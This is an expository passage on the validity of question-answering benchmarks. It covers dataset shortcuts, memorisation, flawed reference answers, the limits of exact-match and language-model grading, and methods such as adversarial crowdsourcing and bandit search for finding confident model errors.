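TriviaQA and Natural Questions weren't designed to test two-step reasoning, but a model can also earn credit on them without fully reading the question and the document. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on five datasets and then damaged the test questions or documents in various ways. The table shows F1 for three of the datasets.

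| Test input | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 58.7 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Document's sentences shuffled | 38.7 | 64.5 | 70.5 |
| First half of the question | 45.8 | 61.4 | 36.4 |
| First word of the question | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.8 |
| No question | 30.4 | 32.7 | 49.5 |

On Natural Questions, the model kept about two thirds of its score when the question was cut to just "who" or "when". This version of the dataset supplies one short paragraph instead of a whole Wikipedia page, and that paragraph may contain only one date. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple rule that returns the first person for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. Without any training, this rule scored an F1 of 36 on Natural Questions and 25 on TriviaQA.

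The scores with no question are harder to interpret. The test sets include questions that the document doesn't answer, and a model gets those right by returning nothing. This is the main reason the SQuAD score rises when the last remaining word of the question is removed. Shuffling the sentences is also a weak test, because a reader who finds the answer in one sentence doesn't need the others in order. TriviaQA's larger drop may be due to its much longer documents.

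In a different experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced some of the answers in the training data with random text from the same document. With half of the answers replaced, F1 on the answerable questions fell only from 71 to 61 for Natural Questions, but from 47 to 11 for TriviaQA. With 90% replaced, F1 was still 19 for Natural Questions, compared with 0 for TriviaQA. Sen and Saffari doubt that a model can learn anything from random text, and take the 19 as a sign that some of the questions are trivial to answer. The score could also reflect a real skill, because a tenth of the training answers were still correct and a model can learn from thousands of good examples.

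Their test of negation gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. They changed questions such as "Who was the Norse leader?" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader?" and checked how often the model still gave the original answer. The model trained on Natural Questions nearly always did, while the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 hardly ever did. The SQuAD 2.0 model may still not have understood the negation, because 85% of the questions containing "n't" in its training data have no answer. It could have learned to return nothing whenever it saw a negative.

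### Building questions that block the shortcut

HotpotQA's builders asked people to write two-step questions and hoped that both steps would be necessary. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) was an early attempt to do better, but a one-paragraph model's F1 was only about 9 points lower on it than on HotpotQA. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead started from single-step questions and joined them only if the second couldn't be answered without the first.

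Suppose a model gets each step of a multi-hop question right with probability p, independently of the other steps. It then answers a k-step question correctly with probability p^k. If it skips to the last step and guesses, it succeeds with probability r, which doesn't depend on k. With p = 0.9, working through every step succeeds 81% of the time on two-step questions and 66% on four-step questions. If r is 0.7, skipping is the better strategy on the four-step questions. A good dataset therefore needs r to be well below p^k.

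Trivedi and colleagues took single-step questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting a pair, they applied two filters:

- They trained models to answer the second question with the linking name blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), and dropped it if the models did too well. Only 26.5% of the second questions survived.
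- They dropped the first question if models could answer it without its paragraph.

MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs with each question, compared with ten in HotpotQA. Its distractors are paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, so that a model can't recognise the useful paragraphs by their style. Crowdworkers wrote the final set of about 25,000 questions, which take two to four steps each.

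Trivedi and colleagues compared the two datasets using equal amounts of training data and the same group of human annotators.

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |

The best model on MuSiQue reached an F1 of about 50, leaving a gap to the human score three times as large as on HotpotQA. This model worked through the steps one by one, and its F1 fell from 58 on two-step questions to 28 on four-step ones. Another model, which read everything at once, scored around 42 regardless of the number of steps. By the argument above, we would expect this from a model that skips steps.

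The two filters blocked shortcuts, since the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32 to 59 without them. They also seem to have done more than remove questions the filtering models found easy, which HotpotQA's builders had done when they chose their test questions. An older type of neural network that played no part in the filtering scored even lower than 32 on the filtered questions, with an F1 of 14.

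The filtering would have achieved little without a careful split between training and test questions. The same single-step question can occur in many longer ones, so Trivedi and colleagues made sure that no part of a test question appeared in training. When they split the questions at random instead, the one-paragraph model's F1 rose from 32 to 85.

### Models that already know the answer

MuSiQue is still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, tests models on the dataset's 2,417 answerable development questions, with the paragraphs provided. But MuSiQue's filters could only remove questions that the models of 2021 could answer from memory. A current language model can very probably name Namibia's first President and his successor without either paragraph.

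The shortcuts in HotpotQA remain even though models have improved. If a model that reads one paragraph at a time can answer a question, a stronger model's right answer doesn't show that it combined two paragraphs. Rhodes and Kang report an answer F1 of 81.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 15 points above that of the one-paragraph BERT. Better reasoning could account for the difference, but so could better reading of single paragraphs or a better memory. Claude may well be good at multi-hop reasoning, but its answer score is only weak evidence of that.

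The problem remains when a model can search the web or a document collection. The model might search for the reserve, learn that it protects bonobos, and then search for the bonobo, or it might remember the answer and search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that general knowledge from training can make a search system look better at searching than it is, and that the usual checks for contamination miss this.

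In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of search systems, a DeepSeek model got an exact match on 37% of the 3,869 test questions without any search results, and Qwen3-32B got 19%. The study needed a fixed model to write the final answer from whatever the search found, and it chose Qwen because with DeepSeek it couldn't have told a better search from an answer the model already knew. Even with Qwen, nearly a fifth of the questions have this problem.

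Some builders of newer benchmarks remove in advance questions that models can answer without the source documents. For *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, the builders had three language models try all 1,604 questions without the documents, then dropped 190 that more than one model got right. As with MuSiQue's filter, a later model may know enough to answer some of the remaining questions without the documents.

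*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by inventing a new world for each test. Its program generates family trees and friendships, gives everyone a job and a hobby, and turns these facts into short articles. It then produces questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" and works out all the correct answers by logic. Because the people are invented for the test, a model can't answer from memory. Knowing that the answer is a person doesn't help much either, because most of the articles are about people.

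The program can vary the number of steps and the number of people separately. With 50 people, all the articles fit into the prompt, and GPT-4o, told to reason step by step, had an F1 of 51. It answered the easiest questions almost perfectly but did much worse as the number of steps grew. With 5,000 people, the articles no longer fit, so the model needed a search tool. When the tool fetched four articles at the start, GPT-4o's F1 was 10 at best, because a search based on the question can't find the friend's article if the question doesn't name the friend. When the model could search repeatedly, its F1 was 37, almost the same as its F1 with repeated searches and 50 people.

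These are old models, and current ones would probably do much better. Gong and colleagues can respond by making the test harder with more steps or people, which isn't possible with HotpotQA. But the text is less realistic. The articles consist of sentences like "The job of David is a farmer", so the test covers following a chain of facts but not understanding ordinary prose. A developer could also train a model on thousands of generated worlds, which might make it good at this kind of puzzle without improving it at much else.

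### When a shorter route is good enough

One can object that a model makes no mistake when it finds a valid shorter route or already knows the answer. If Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, a person would also see no need to check whether he was the father of American shipbuilding, and we would think that sensible.

This is a good reply if the claim is only that the model answers similar questions correctly when given similar documents. A company that wants short factual answers from a familiar collection has little reason to care how the model finds them. The reply is strongest when the evidence is redundant, because the shorter route then works whatever other documents are present.

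It is less convincing for the bonobo question. Picking the only animal works because the system is given ten paragraphs that include the answer and mention no other animal. In the full-wiki setting, where a system has to search Wikipedia, the one-paragraph model's F1 fell from 67 to 38. Min and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the search missing the right paragraphs. But when they added the two right paragraphs to 500 that the search had found, F1 was still only 53, so the extra competing paragraphs also lowered the score.

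The reply fails if the claim is that the model can combine facts or will notice when one is missing. Suppose a user asks about the shipbuilder who founded a company, but the founder was a banker. A model that ignores the description will name the banker and leave the user's error uncorrected. A second version of MuSiQue tests something close to this. It includes each question twice, once with all the necessary paragraphs and once with the answer to one of its steps removed, and a model gets credit only if it recognises which is which. The one-paragraph model scored 36 on the first version and 2 on this one.

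## Incomplete reference answers and strict grading

A model can read the documents, reason correctly, give the right answer and still be marked wrong, because the grader only compares its answer with the one stored in the dataset. In Natural Questions, the reference answer to a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico today is K'iche', a Maya people who live mostly in Guatemala. A model that gives the correct answer, mestizos, scores zero.

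Mistakes like this can stop a score from rising while the ability behind it is still improving. Suppose a share e of a benchmark's reference answers is wrong. A model answers a share a of the other questions correctly, and on the faulty questions it gives the same wrong answer as the dataset a share m of the time. Its score is

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A model that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. It can only score higher by raising m, which means giving the dataset's wrong answers. It could learn some of these from a leaked copy of the test, or pick up the annotators' habits from the training set. Points above 1 − e therefore measure agreement with the dataset's mistakes, and since e is usually unknown, so is the score at which this begins.

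### How good the reference answers are

Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked the quality of their own dataset, Natural Questions. Four experts, who had written the annotators' guidelines, judged a sample of answers and then met to settle their disagreements. They rated 51% of the short answers as clearly correct, 33% as correct but debatable, and 16% as wrong. Counting the debatable ones as correct gives a precision of 84%.

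Some of the debates concerned very small doubts. For the question of who first saw Earth from space, one annotator chose a passage about Yuri Gagarin's flight. The experts called this debatable because "space" and "outer space" might not be the same, and because his capsule might not have had a window.

The 16% is not the e in the formula, so it doesn't put the ceiling at 84%. An answer counted as "wrong" if the page gave no convincing evidence for it, even if it was true. The figure also describes a single annotator's answers, while each test question has five annotators, at least one of whom may have found a good answer. But the five often disagree. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2021) reports that two annotators agreed only 79% of the time on whether a question had an answer at all.

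### Why a good answer can fail

A question can have several valid answers. The first Harry Potter film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so either date is a good answer to when it came out. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions from the open version of Natural Questions. The workers found more than one for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. This count is generous, because they were looking for alternatives. Asked how many episodes a season of *The Seven Deadly Sins* has, they gave both 25 and 26, depending on whether a bonus episode counts.

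*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions with incompatible readings from those with one reading and several compatible answers. The question about the film's release date is in the first group, and the question of where blood goes after the right ventricle, which drew 11 different correct answers, is in the second. A longer list of reference answers would help with both, but only a clearer question would show which release date the user wanted.

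Some reference answers go out of date. One user asked Google when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out. The crowdworkers for *AmbigQA* listed dates for three seasons up to October 2017, and none of those is right today. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five datasets. By July 2025, the reference answer was out of date for 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and 37% of those in TriviaQA. The lookup was right about 90% of the time, so some of the apparent changes are probably lookup errors.

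Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer. For seven of the eight models they tested, this happened on 10% to 16% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions. The figure for GPT-4o mini was 24%, which would mean that it gave the current answer to almost every question whose reference answer was outdated. That is hard to believe of a small model. GPT-4o mini had also extracted the answers treated as current from the web pages, so the test partly compared the model with itself.

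Some questions contain false assumptions. One in Natural Questions assumes that a Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009. The most helpful reply would point this out, but exact match and F1 can't give credit for it. A question like this appears in the open version of the dataset only if an annotator missed the mistake and gave a short answer.

A HotpotQA question asks which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers voices in French. The only reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so the alias "Salma Hayek" scores 0 by exact match and 0.8 by F1.

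The K'iche' answer is one kind of plain error. Asai and Choi found another, in which the annotator marked a question as unanswerable although the page contained the answer. In the original version of Natural Questions, a system can lose credit for finding such an answer.

### What happened when people regraded the answers

*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examines how much these problems distort scores, using answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference answer, and they could look things up. A third person decided the 13.6% of answers on which they disagreed.

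The table shows seven of the systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, answered from memory, while the others searched Wikipedia. The last column shows the results when InstructGPT graded the answers.

| System | Exact match | Rank | Human grading | Rank | Graded by InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 12 | 71.4 | 4 (tied) | 77.1 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 11 | 75.8 | 1 | 67.8 |
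| DPR | 45.9 | 10 | 58.8 | 12 | 55.1 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 8 | 64.8 | 11 | 61.5 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 4 (tied) | 73.1 | 2 (tied) | 70.4 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 3 | 67.1 | 8 | 64.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 1 | 73.1 | 2 (tied) | 68.4 |

The two versions of InstructGPT came last when graded by exact match, so anyone relying on that measure would have concluded that InstructGPT knew very little. When people judged the answers, one version came first and the other tied for fourth. The first place is uncertain, because a lead of 2.7 points on 301 questions is smaller than the standard error of the gap, about 3.6 points. But chance can't explain a rise from 12.6% under exact match to 71.4% under human judgment.

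Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match had rejected. About half had the same meaning as the reference answer. Many of these put the reference answer in a sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Another 21% answered questions that have several possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. A further 15% were more or less detailed than the reference, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960". Only 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. Most of the lost points were therefore due to the scoring rule, and a better grader could recover them without any change to the dataset.

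Human judgments of answers can also be doubtful. Kamalloo and colleagues count "Jack Nicholson" as a wrong answer when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, because he won in 1976. But he won for a film released in 1975, and people often refer to the awards by the year of the films.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) describes a similar exercise with five systems on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, human grading raised GPT-4's score from 61.8% to 80.3% and changed the ranking of all five systems. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's score rose only from 82.1% to 86.8%, and the ranking stayed the same. A likely reason is that TriviaQA lists many more reference answers per question.

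These results help explain why GPT-5.2 scores only 58.1% on Natural Questions. If human graders accepted about 80% of GPT-4's answers in 2023, a much stronger model probably doesn't get 42% of the questions wrong. Scores on the dataset seem to have plateaued at a low level more because correct answers are marked wrong than because models lack knowledge.

### Grading by a language model

Human grading is too slow for routine use, so evaluators increasingly use a second language model as the grader. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the grader receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and marks that last answer correct or incorrect.

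Using a language model as the grader prevents most of the wrong rejections caused by strict matching. When Kamalloo and colleagues used GPT-4 as the grader, the number of good answers rejected fell from 493 to 137. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared several graders with human judgments of 1,288 answers from four datasets, including HotpotQA. Their best grader's verdicts correlated with the human judgments at 0.85, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match.

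Exact match did so badly partly because the models in that study gave wordy answers, such as "38 years" where the reference answer was a bare number. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% by exact match, and the smaller, related Mistral 7B scored 14.8%. When a language model graded the answers, the order reversed, with Mixtral at 84.6% and Mistral at 75.5%.

How often a grader is wrong depends on how hard the answers are to compare:

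- On 100 TriviaQA answers, GPT-5 mini agreed with the majority of five human judges 99% of the time, according to *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026).
- For 100 judgments on HotpotQA, *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) reports that the grader accepted every good answer, and that 98.9% of the answers it accepted were good.
- When the answers were lists, a grader agreed with people on 92.8% of the individual items in *ListQA* (2026).
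- On questions about legislation, agreement was 88.3% in *Beyond Case Law* (2026).

In the legal study, the grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. People judged 72.0% of the answers correct, while the grader accepted 62.1%, so it understated the model's accuracy by about 10 points. Graders can also be too lenient. In the study by Ho, Huang and colleagues, the grader agreed least with human judgment on questions about jobs, with a correlation of 0.35. One question was which profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model listed five professions, which the grader accepted but the human judge did not.

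Long, confident answers cause a more serious kind of leniency. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, InstructGPT, given no examples, got 86 of the 301 questions wrong. As graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those wrong answers and GPT-4 accepted nine. That is why the table shows InstructGPT scoring higher with no examples than with 64 when a language model graded the answers, but lower when people did.

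A language model grader can't reliably repair the dataset. If it follows the reference answer, it will reject "mestizos". If it relies on its own knowledge instead, the score depends on that knowledge, which *Judging Against the Reference* treats as a failure. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same dilemma. Graders that see only the reference answers inherit the gaps in them, while graders without reference answers tend to accept wrong answers. Averaging several graders doesn't remove an error they all share.

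### Cleaning the benchmarks

The alternative is to correct the dataset by hand. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this for samples from 15 older benchmarks, including HotpotQA, and called the results platinum benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers, added valid alternatives, and dropped questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or too open-ended. One dropped question, from SQuAD 2.0, was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

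They then tested 24 models, all from January 2025 or earlier. The table gives results for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Dropped | Corrected | Average errors per model, before | Average errors, after | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
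| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

For HotpotQA, the cleaning removed nearly all the errors, and four models answered all 184 remaining questions correctly. Differences in wording alone don't explain the drop in errors, because Vendrow and colleagues had already used GPT-4o to accept equivalent answers when they counted errors on the original questions.

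On most of the other benchmarks, real failures remained. Each of the 24 models got at least one of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions wrong. One Winograd question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

Anyone who blamed the last few errors on bad questions would have missed that some of them followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake in about 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

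The cleaned sets may still contain mistakes, because nobody inspects a question when every model agrees with a wrong reference answer. The researchers also saw the models' answers when they decided which alternatives to accept, which may have made them more generous than someone working from the question alone. The particular failures are dated, and current models would probably avoid many of them, since stronger models generally made fewer errors.

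Recent benchmarks written by experts also contain bad questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a benchmark of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. It reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### How 5% of wrong answers hides a fortyfold difference

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 of the reference answers are wrong. Model A correctly answers 96% of the 950 questions with correct reference answers, and model B answers 99.9% of them correctly. Neither model matches the wrong reference answer on any of the other 50.

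| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors on the 950 sound questions | 38 | 1 |
| Correct answers that the grader rejects, or other misses, on the 50 faulty questions | 50 | 50 |
| Total marked wrong | 88 | 51 |
| Score | 91.2% | 94.9% |

Model A fails about 40 times as often as model B on sound questions, but its recorded error rate is only 1.7 times as high. The gap in scores is still 3.7 points, close to the true 3.9, so a large enough test would rank the two models correctly. But readers can't tell from the scores that model B is nearly perfect and model A isn't, because a perfect model would also get model A's score of 91.2% if 8.8% of the reference answers were wrong instead of 5%.

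A smaller test might not even rank the models correctly. With 250 questions, the size of Vendrow and colleagues' HotpotQA sample, a gap of 3.7 points is about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. If all 250 questions were sound, the gap would be about 3.1 standard errors. Memorisation could also erase the gap. If model A had learned 37 of the 50 wrong answers from a leaked copy of the test, it would score 94.9%, the same as model B.

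The difference matters most when a model has to get many steps right in a row. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time has a 44% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 98%.

### Too little credit and too much

Strict grading and wrong reference answers make models look worse than they are, but the share of errors they explain can differ greatly between benchmarks. Cleaning removed 91% of the errors on HotpotQA but only about 5% on the high-school maths questions. The scores alone don't show this difference, since the models in Vendrow and colleagues' study averaged about 90% on the original HotpotQA sample and 92% on the maths.

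The number of faulty questions isn't enough to work out how many of a model's errors are real either. About 9% of the sampled GSM8K questions were faulty, and the models missed only 3.4% of the questions on average. Half of those errors were real, even though there were enough faulty questions to account for all of them. The models had given the expected answer to most of the faulty questions, so m in the formula was well above zero. They may have guessed what the writer meant or seen the answer in training.

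The only way to find out how reliable a model is on an old benchmark is to read the questions it got wrong. A lenient grader is usually enough for a rough picture of what a model knows, and exact match is the greater risk there. But when one failure in a hundred is too many, dismissing failures without reading them is more dangerous.

Cleaned benchmarks are also too small to prove high reliability. If a model makes no errors on n questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 184 cleaned HotpotQA questions, that is 1.6%. Showing that a model is right 99.9% of the time would require about 3,000 sound questions, all answered correctly.

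## Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in evaluation design

If a model answers 3,000 sound questions without a mistake, it is probably right at least 99.9% of the time on questions of that kind. It may fail far more often on the other kinds of questions that users will ask. Whether anyone notices these failures depends on whether the evaluator thought to test such questions and whether the model shows doubt when it is wrong. Researchers describe both with the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", which Donald Rumsfeld made famous in 2002 as US defence secretary.

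### Two meanings of the same terms

A known unknown is a type of failure that somebody has identified and can therefore test for or warn about. For example, SQuAD 2.0 includes 50,000 questions that have no answer, added to test whether systems would answer them anyway. An unknown unknown is a type of failure that nobody has identified. Until Vendrow and colleagues read through models' mistakes, rounding an exact answer of 737 buses up to 738 was probably one.

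For a model, a known unknown is a question it gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one it gets wrong with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the terms in this sense. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains why confidence matters. If a program has low confidence about whether a photo shows a cat, a person can check the photo, but nobody checks when confidence is high, so a wrong label goes uncorrected.

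An example from Lakkaraju and colleagues shows how the two meanings are related. Suppose developers train a program to tell cats from dogs on photos in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Because colour alone separates them, the program may learn to judge by colour and then label a white dog as a cat.

| | The evaluator has thought of white dogs | Nobody has thought of white dogs |
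|---|---|---|
| **The program is unsure about them** | The test measures the errors, and in use the program can pass such photos to a person. | The test misses the errors, but the person who checks the doubtful photos may notice how many show white dogs. |
| **The program confidently calls them cats** | The test measures the errors, but in use nothing marks out the photos with wrong labels. | The test misses the errors, and nothing in use draws attention to them. |

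When someone discovers the problem with white dogs, it becomes a known unknown for the evaluator, but the program's confidence doesn't change until its developers retrain it.

### What a perfect score leaves open

The open version of Natural Questions has 3,610 test questions. Suppose that all the reference answers were sound and that a model got every question right. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, or about 0.08%. (A model that fails on a share p of such questions gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n.)

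The limit of 0.08% holds only for questions drawn in the same way, which in this case means Google queries of at least eight words that led to a Wikipedia page and have a short answer. If a share w of real use consists of questions of a kind that is absent from the test, the overall failure rate is

f = (1 − w) × f_tested + w × f_untested

Suppose w, the share of questions of a kind the test doesn't cover, is 2%, and the model fails on half of them. In a million questions, the test would miss these 10,000 failures, or 1% of all use. The model would fail on at most about 800 questions of the kind the test does cover. A test with ten times as many questions, drawn in the same way, could lower that limit to about 80, but the 10,000 would stay the same.

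A random sample of real use would work much better. Among 3,610 questions sampled this way, about 72 would be of the kind the original test lacks, and the model would fail on about 36 of them. The original test misses a failure this common because of how the evaluator chose the questions, not because it has too few. But even a random sample can miss rare failures. If a kind of question makes up one in 10,000, a random sample of 3,610 has a 70% chance of not including it, although it would come up about 100 times in a million questions.

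The untested share may also be much larger than 2%. In the original Natural Questions, 51% of the questions had no answer on the page, and the open version leaves them all out. That gap is a known unknown, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested for it. An evaluator who has only the test can't estimate w for a kind of question that nobody has noticed.

### Paying people to find confident errors

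Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, looked for failures that are both rare and confident. Their example is a firm whose program detects web pages with hate speech, so that advertisers can keep their ads off them. Usually nobody ever finds out about a page that the program missed. (Credit card fraud is easier to study, because customers report charges they didn't make.)

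Random checks are also very inefficient here, because fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the program correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless (0.001 × 0.05 = 1/20,000). Those pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the program wrongly flagged.

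Inspectors often save effort by checking the pages about which the program is least certain. This turns up more errors, but they are errors that the program's own doubt already pointed to. Attenberg and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to look for pages that would fool the program. They had to redesign the task twice:

- At first, workers earned one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page that the program misjudged. Other people had to confirm the misjudgment, which could take hours, so the workers couldn't tell how well they were doing.
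- When the workers could see the program's verdict at once, they mostly sent in harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easy to find. Some sent random pages and insisted that the program was wrong.
- In the final design, missed hate speech and wrongly flagged pages became separate tasks, and the bonus grew with the program's confidence. A worker earned the full 50 cents only if the program had been almost certain and wrong.

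Attenberg and colleagues compared this with a standard check, in which students inspected a random sample of pages spread evenly across the program's confidence levels. The students found errors in 9% of pages for the program that detected hate speech and 16% for the one that detected adult content, compared with 27% and just over 25% of the pages that workers submitted. The comparison favors the workers because they could see how the program classified a page before submitting it and drop the attempts that hadn't worked.

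The program had been 100% confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that the workers found, while most of the errors that the students found were close calls. The workers' set of errors also had something in common, since a new model that Attenberg and colleagues trained on it learned to tell the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly well. That model was of little use on the students' set, and a model trained on the students' set was of little use on the workers'. So the workers had found whole areas that the program handled badly and that the usual check had missed.

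A search like this can prove that a blind spot exists, but it doesn't measure how often the program fails in use, because the 27% is a share of pages that people picked to make the program fail.

### Contests against a live model

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed making such contests a regular form of benchmarking. On their website, people write examples that they hope a model will get wrong, see its answer immediately, and explain why they think it made the mistake. Others check that the answer was wrong. Researchers then use the examples to test current models and to train a stronger one, which becomes the opponent in the next round.

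For question answering, crowdworkers first tried to fool BiDAF and two stronger models. Each worker saw a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, wrote a question about it and marked the answer. Unlike Attenberg and colleagues, Dynabench's organisers did not pay more for confident errors, so they were mainly looking for failures that evaluators hadn't anticipated.

The best evidence in *Dynabench* comes from ANLI, which some of the same researchers had already collected in this way. In ANLI, a model has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Models that scored over 90% on two standard tests of this skill couldn't get above 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds, where guessing would give about a third. So the standard scores had hidden serious weaknesses. But the 50% is no better as an estimate of reliability, because people wrote these examples to defeat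 models of the same type.

Writing examples that fool a model takes more work as models improve. In ANLI's later rounds, crowdworkers succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts, and Kiela and colleagues expected that expert linguists would have to take over. They also cite a similar project on reading passages, in which stronger models made each successful question slower to write. Human scores fell too, so part of the added difficulty came from questions that are hard for anyone.

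The examples also depend on which model people were trying to fool, and a different model may have different weaknesses. To reduce this problem in ANLI's fourth round, Kiela and colleagues had people write examples against two models with different designs.

People testing a model can only find failures that they think to look for and that the task lets them look for. Someone who has to write a question about a Wikipedia passage won't discover what the model does in a long conversation, or when a user asks about something that happened yesterday. If nobody can fool the model any more, it may still have weaknesses that the task doesn't test.

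*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a contest in which participants searched an existing collection for photos that image classifiers would label wrongly. Test sets contain few photos that are hard to label because the scene itself is ambiguous, though such photos are common in life. A contest of this kind can partly make up for the shortage, but participants can't find kinds of photos that the collection lacks.

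### Searching by algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to leave more of the search to a computer. They assumed that confident errors tend to cluster, so that one mislabelled white dog suggests there are more. Their method needs only the program's labels and confidence scores, and works roughly like this for the cat-and-dog program:

1. Take every photo that the program labels a cat with more than 65% confidence.
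2. Sort these photos into groups with similar visual features and similar confidence.
3. Ask a person for the true label of one photo from each group.
4. Keep choosing photos from whichever group looks most promising, until the budget runs out.

The last step is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. At each turn the algorithm picks the group i with the highest value of

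average payoff of group i so far + bonus for uncertainty about group i

The algorithm receives a reward of 1 for finding an error, minus a small penalty for the person's time. The bonus is larger for groups the algorithm has rarely tried, which keeps it from staying with the first group where it happens to find errors. The average gives less weight to older results because a group yields less reward as its errors are found.

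Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with a budget for checking a fifth of the confident predictions. The method came closer to the best possible total reward than checking predictions at random, starting with the least confident, or starting with those that differed most from the training data. In the photo experiment, three of the groups consisted of white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm soon chose fewer photos from the white cat group, which the program had seen in training and mostly labelled correctly.

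These experiments suited the method. In three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the blind spots by removing whole groups of examples from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. In the fourth, they trained a program on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, which is closer to what happens in practice. A threshold of 65% is also low when there are only two labels, so the programs made some of the errors with only mild confidence.

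More basically, the algorithm can search only the data it receives. If the collection contains no white dogs, it can't find the model's errors on white dogs. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* addresses this by involving people again. An algorithm works out simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers challenge them. Most people shown a rule such as "white animals are cats" would immediately think of a white dog.

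### Studying real use

Evaluators can also examine records of what a model did when people used it. This removes the sampling problem in the million-question example, because nobody has to guess what users will ask. But the failures in these records aren't labeled. If a model gives someone the wrong year for a film, that person may never find out, let alone report it.

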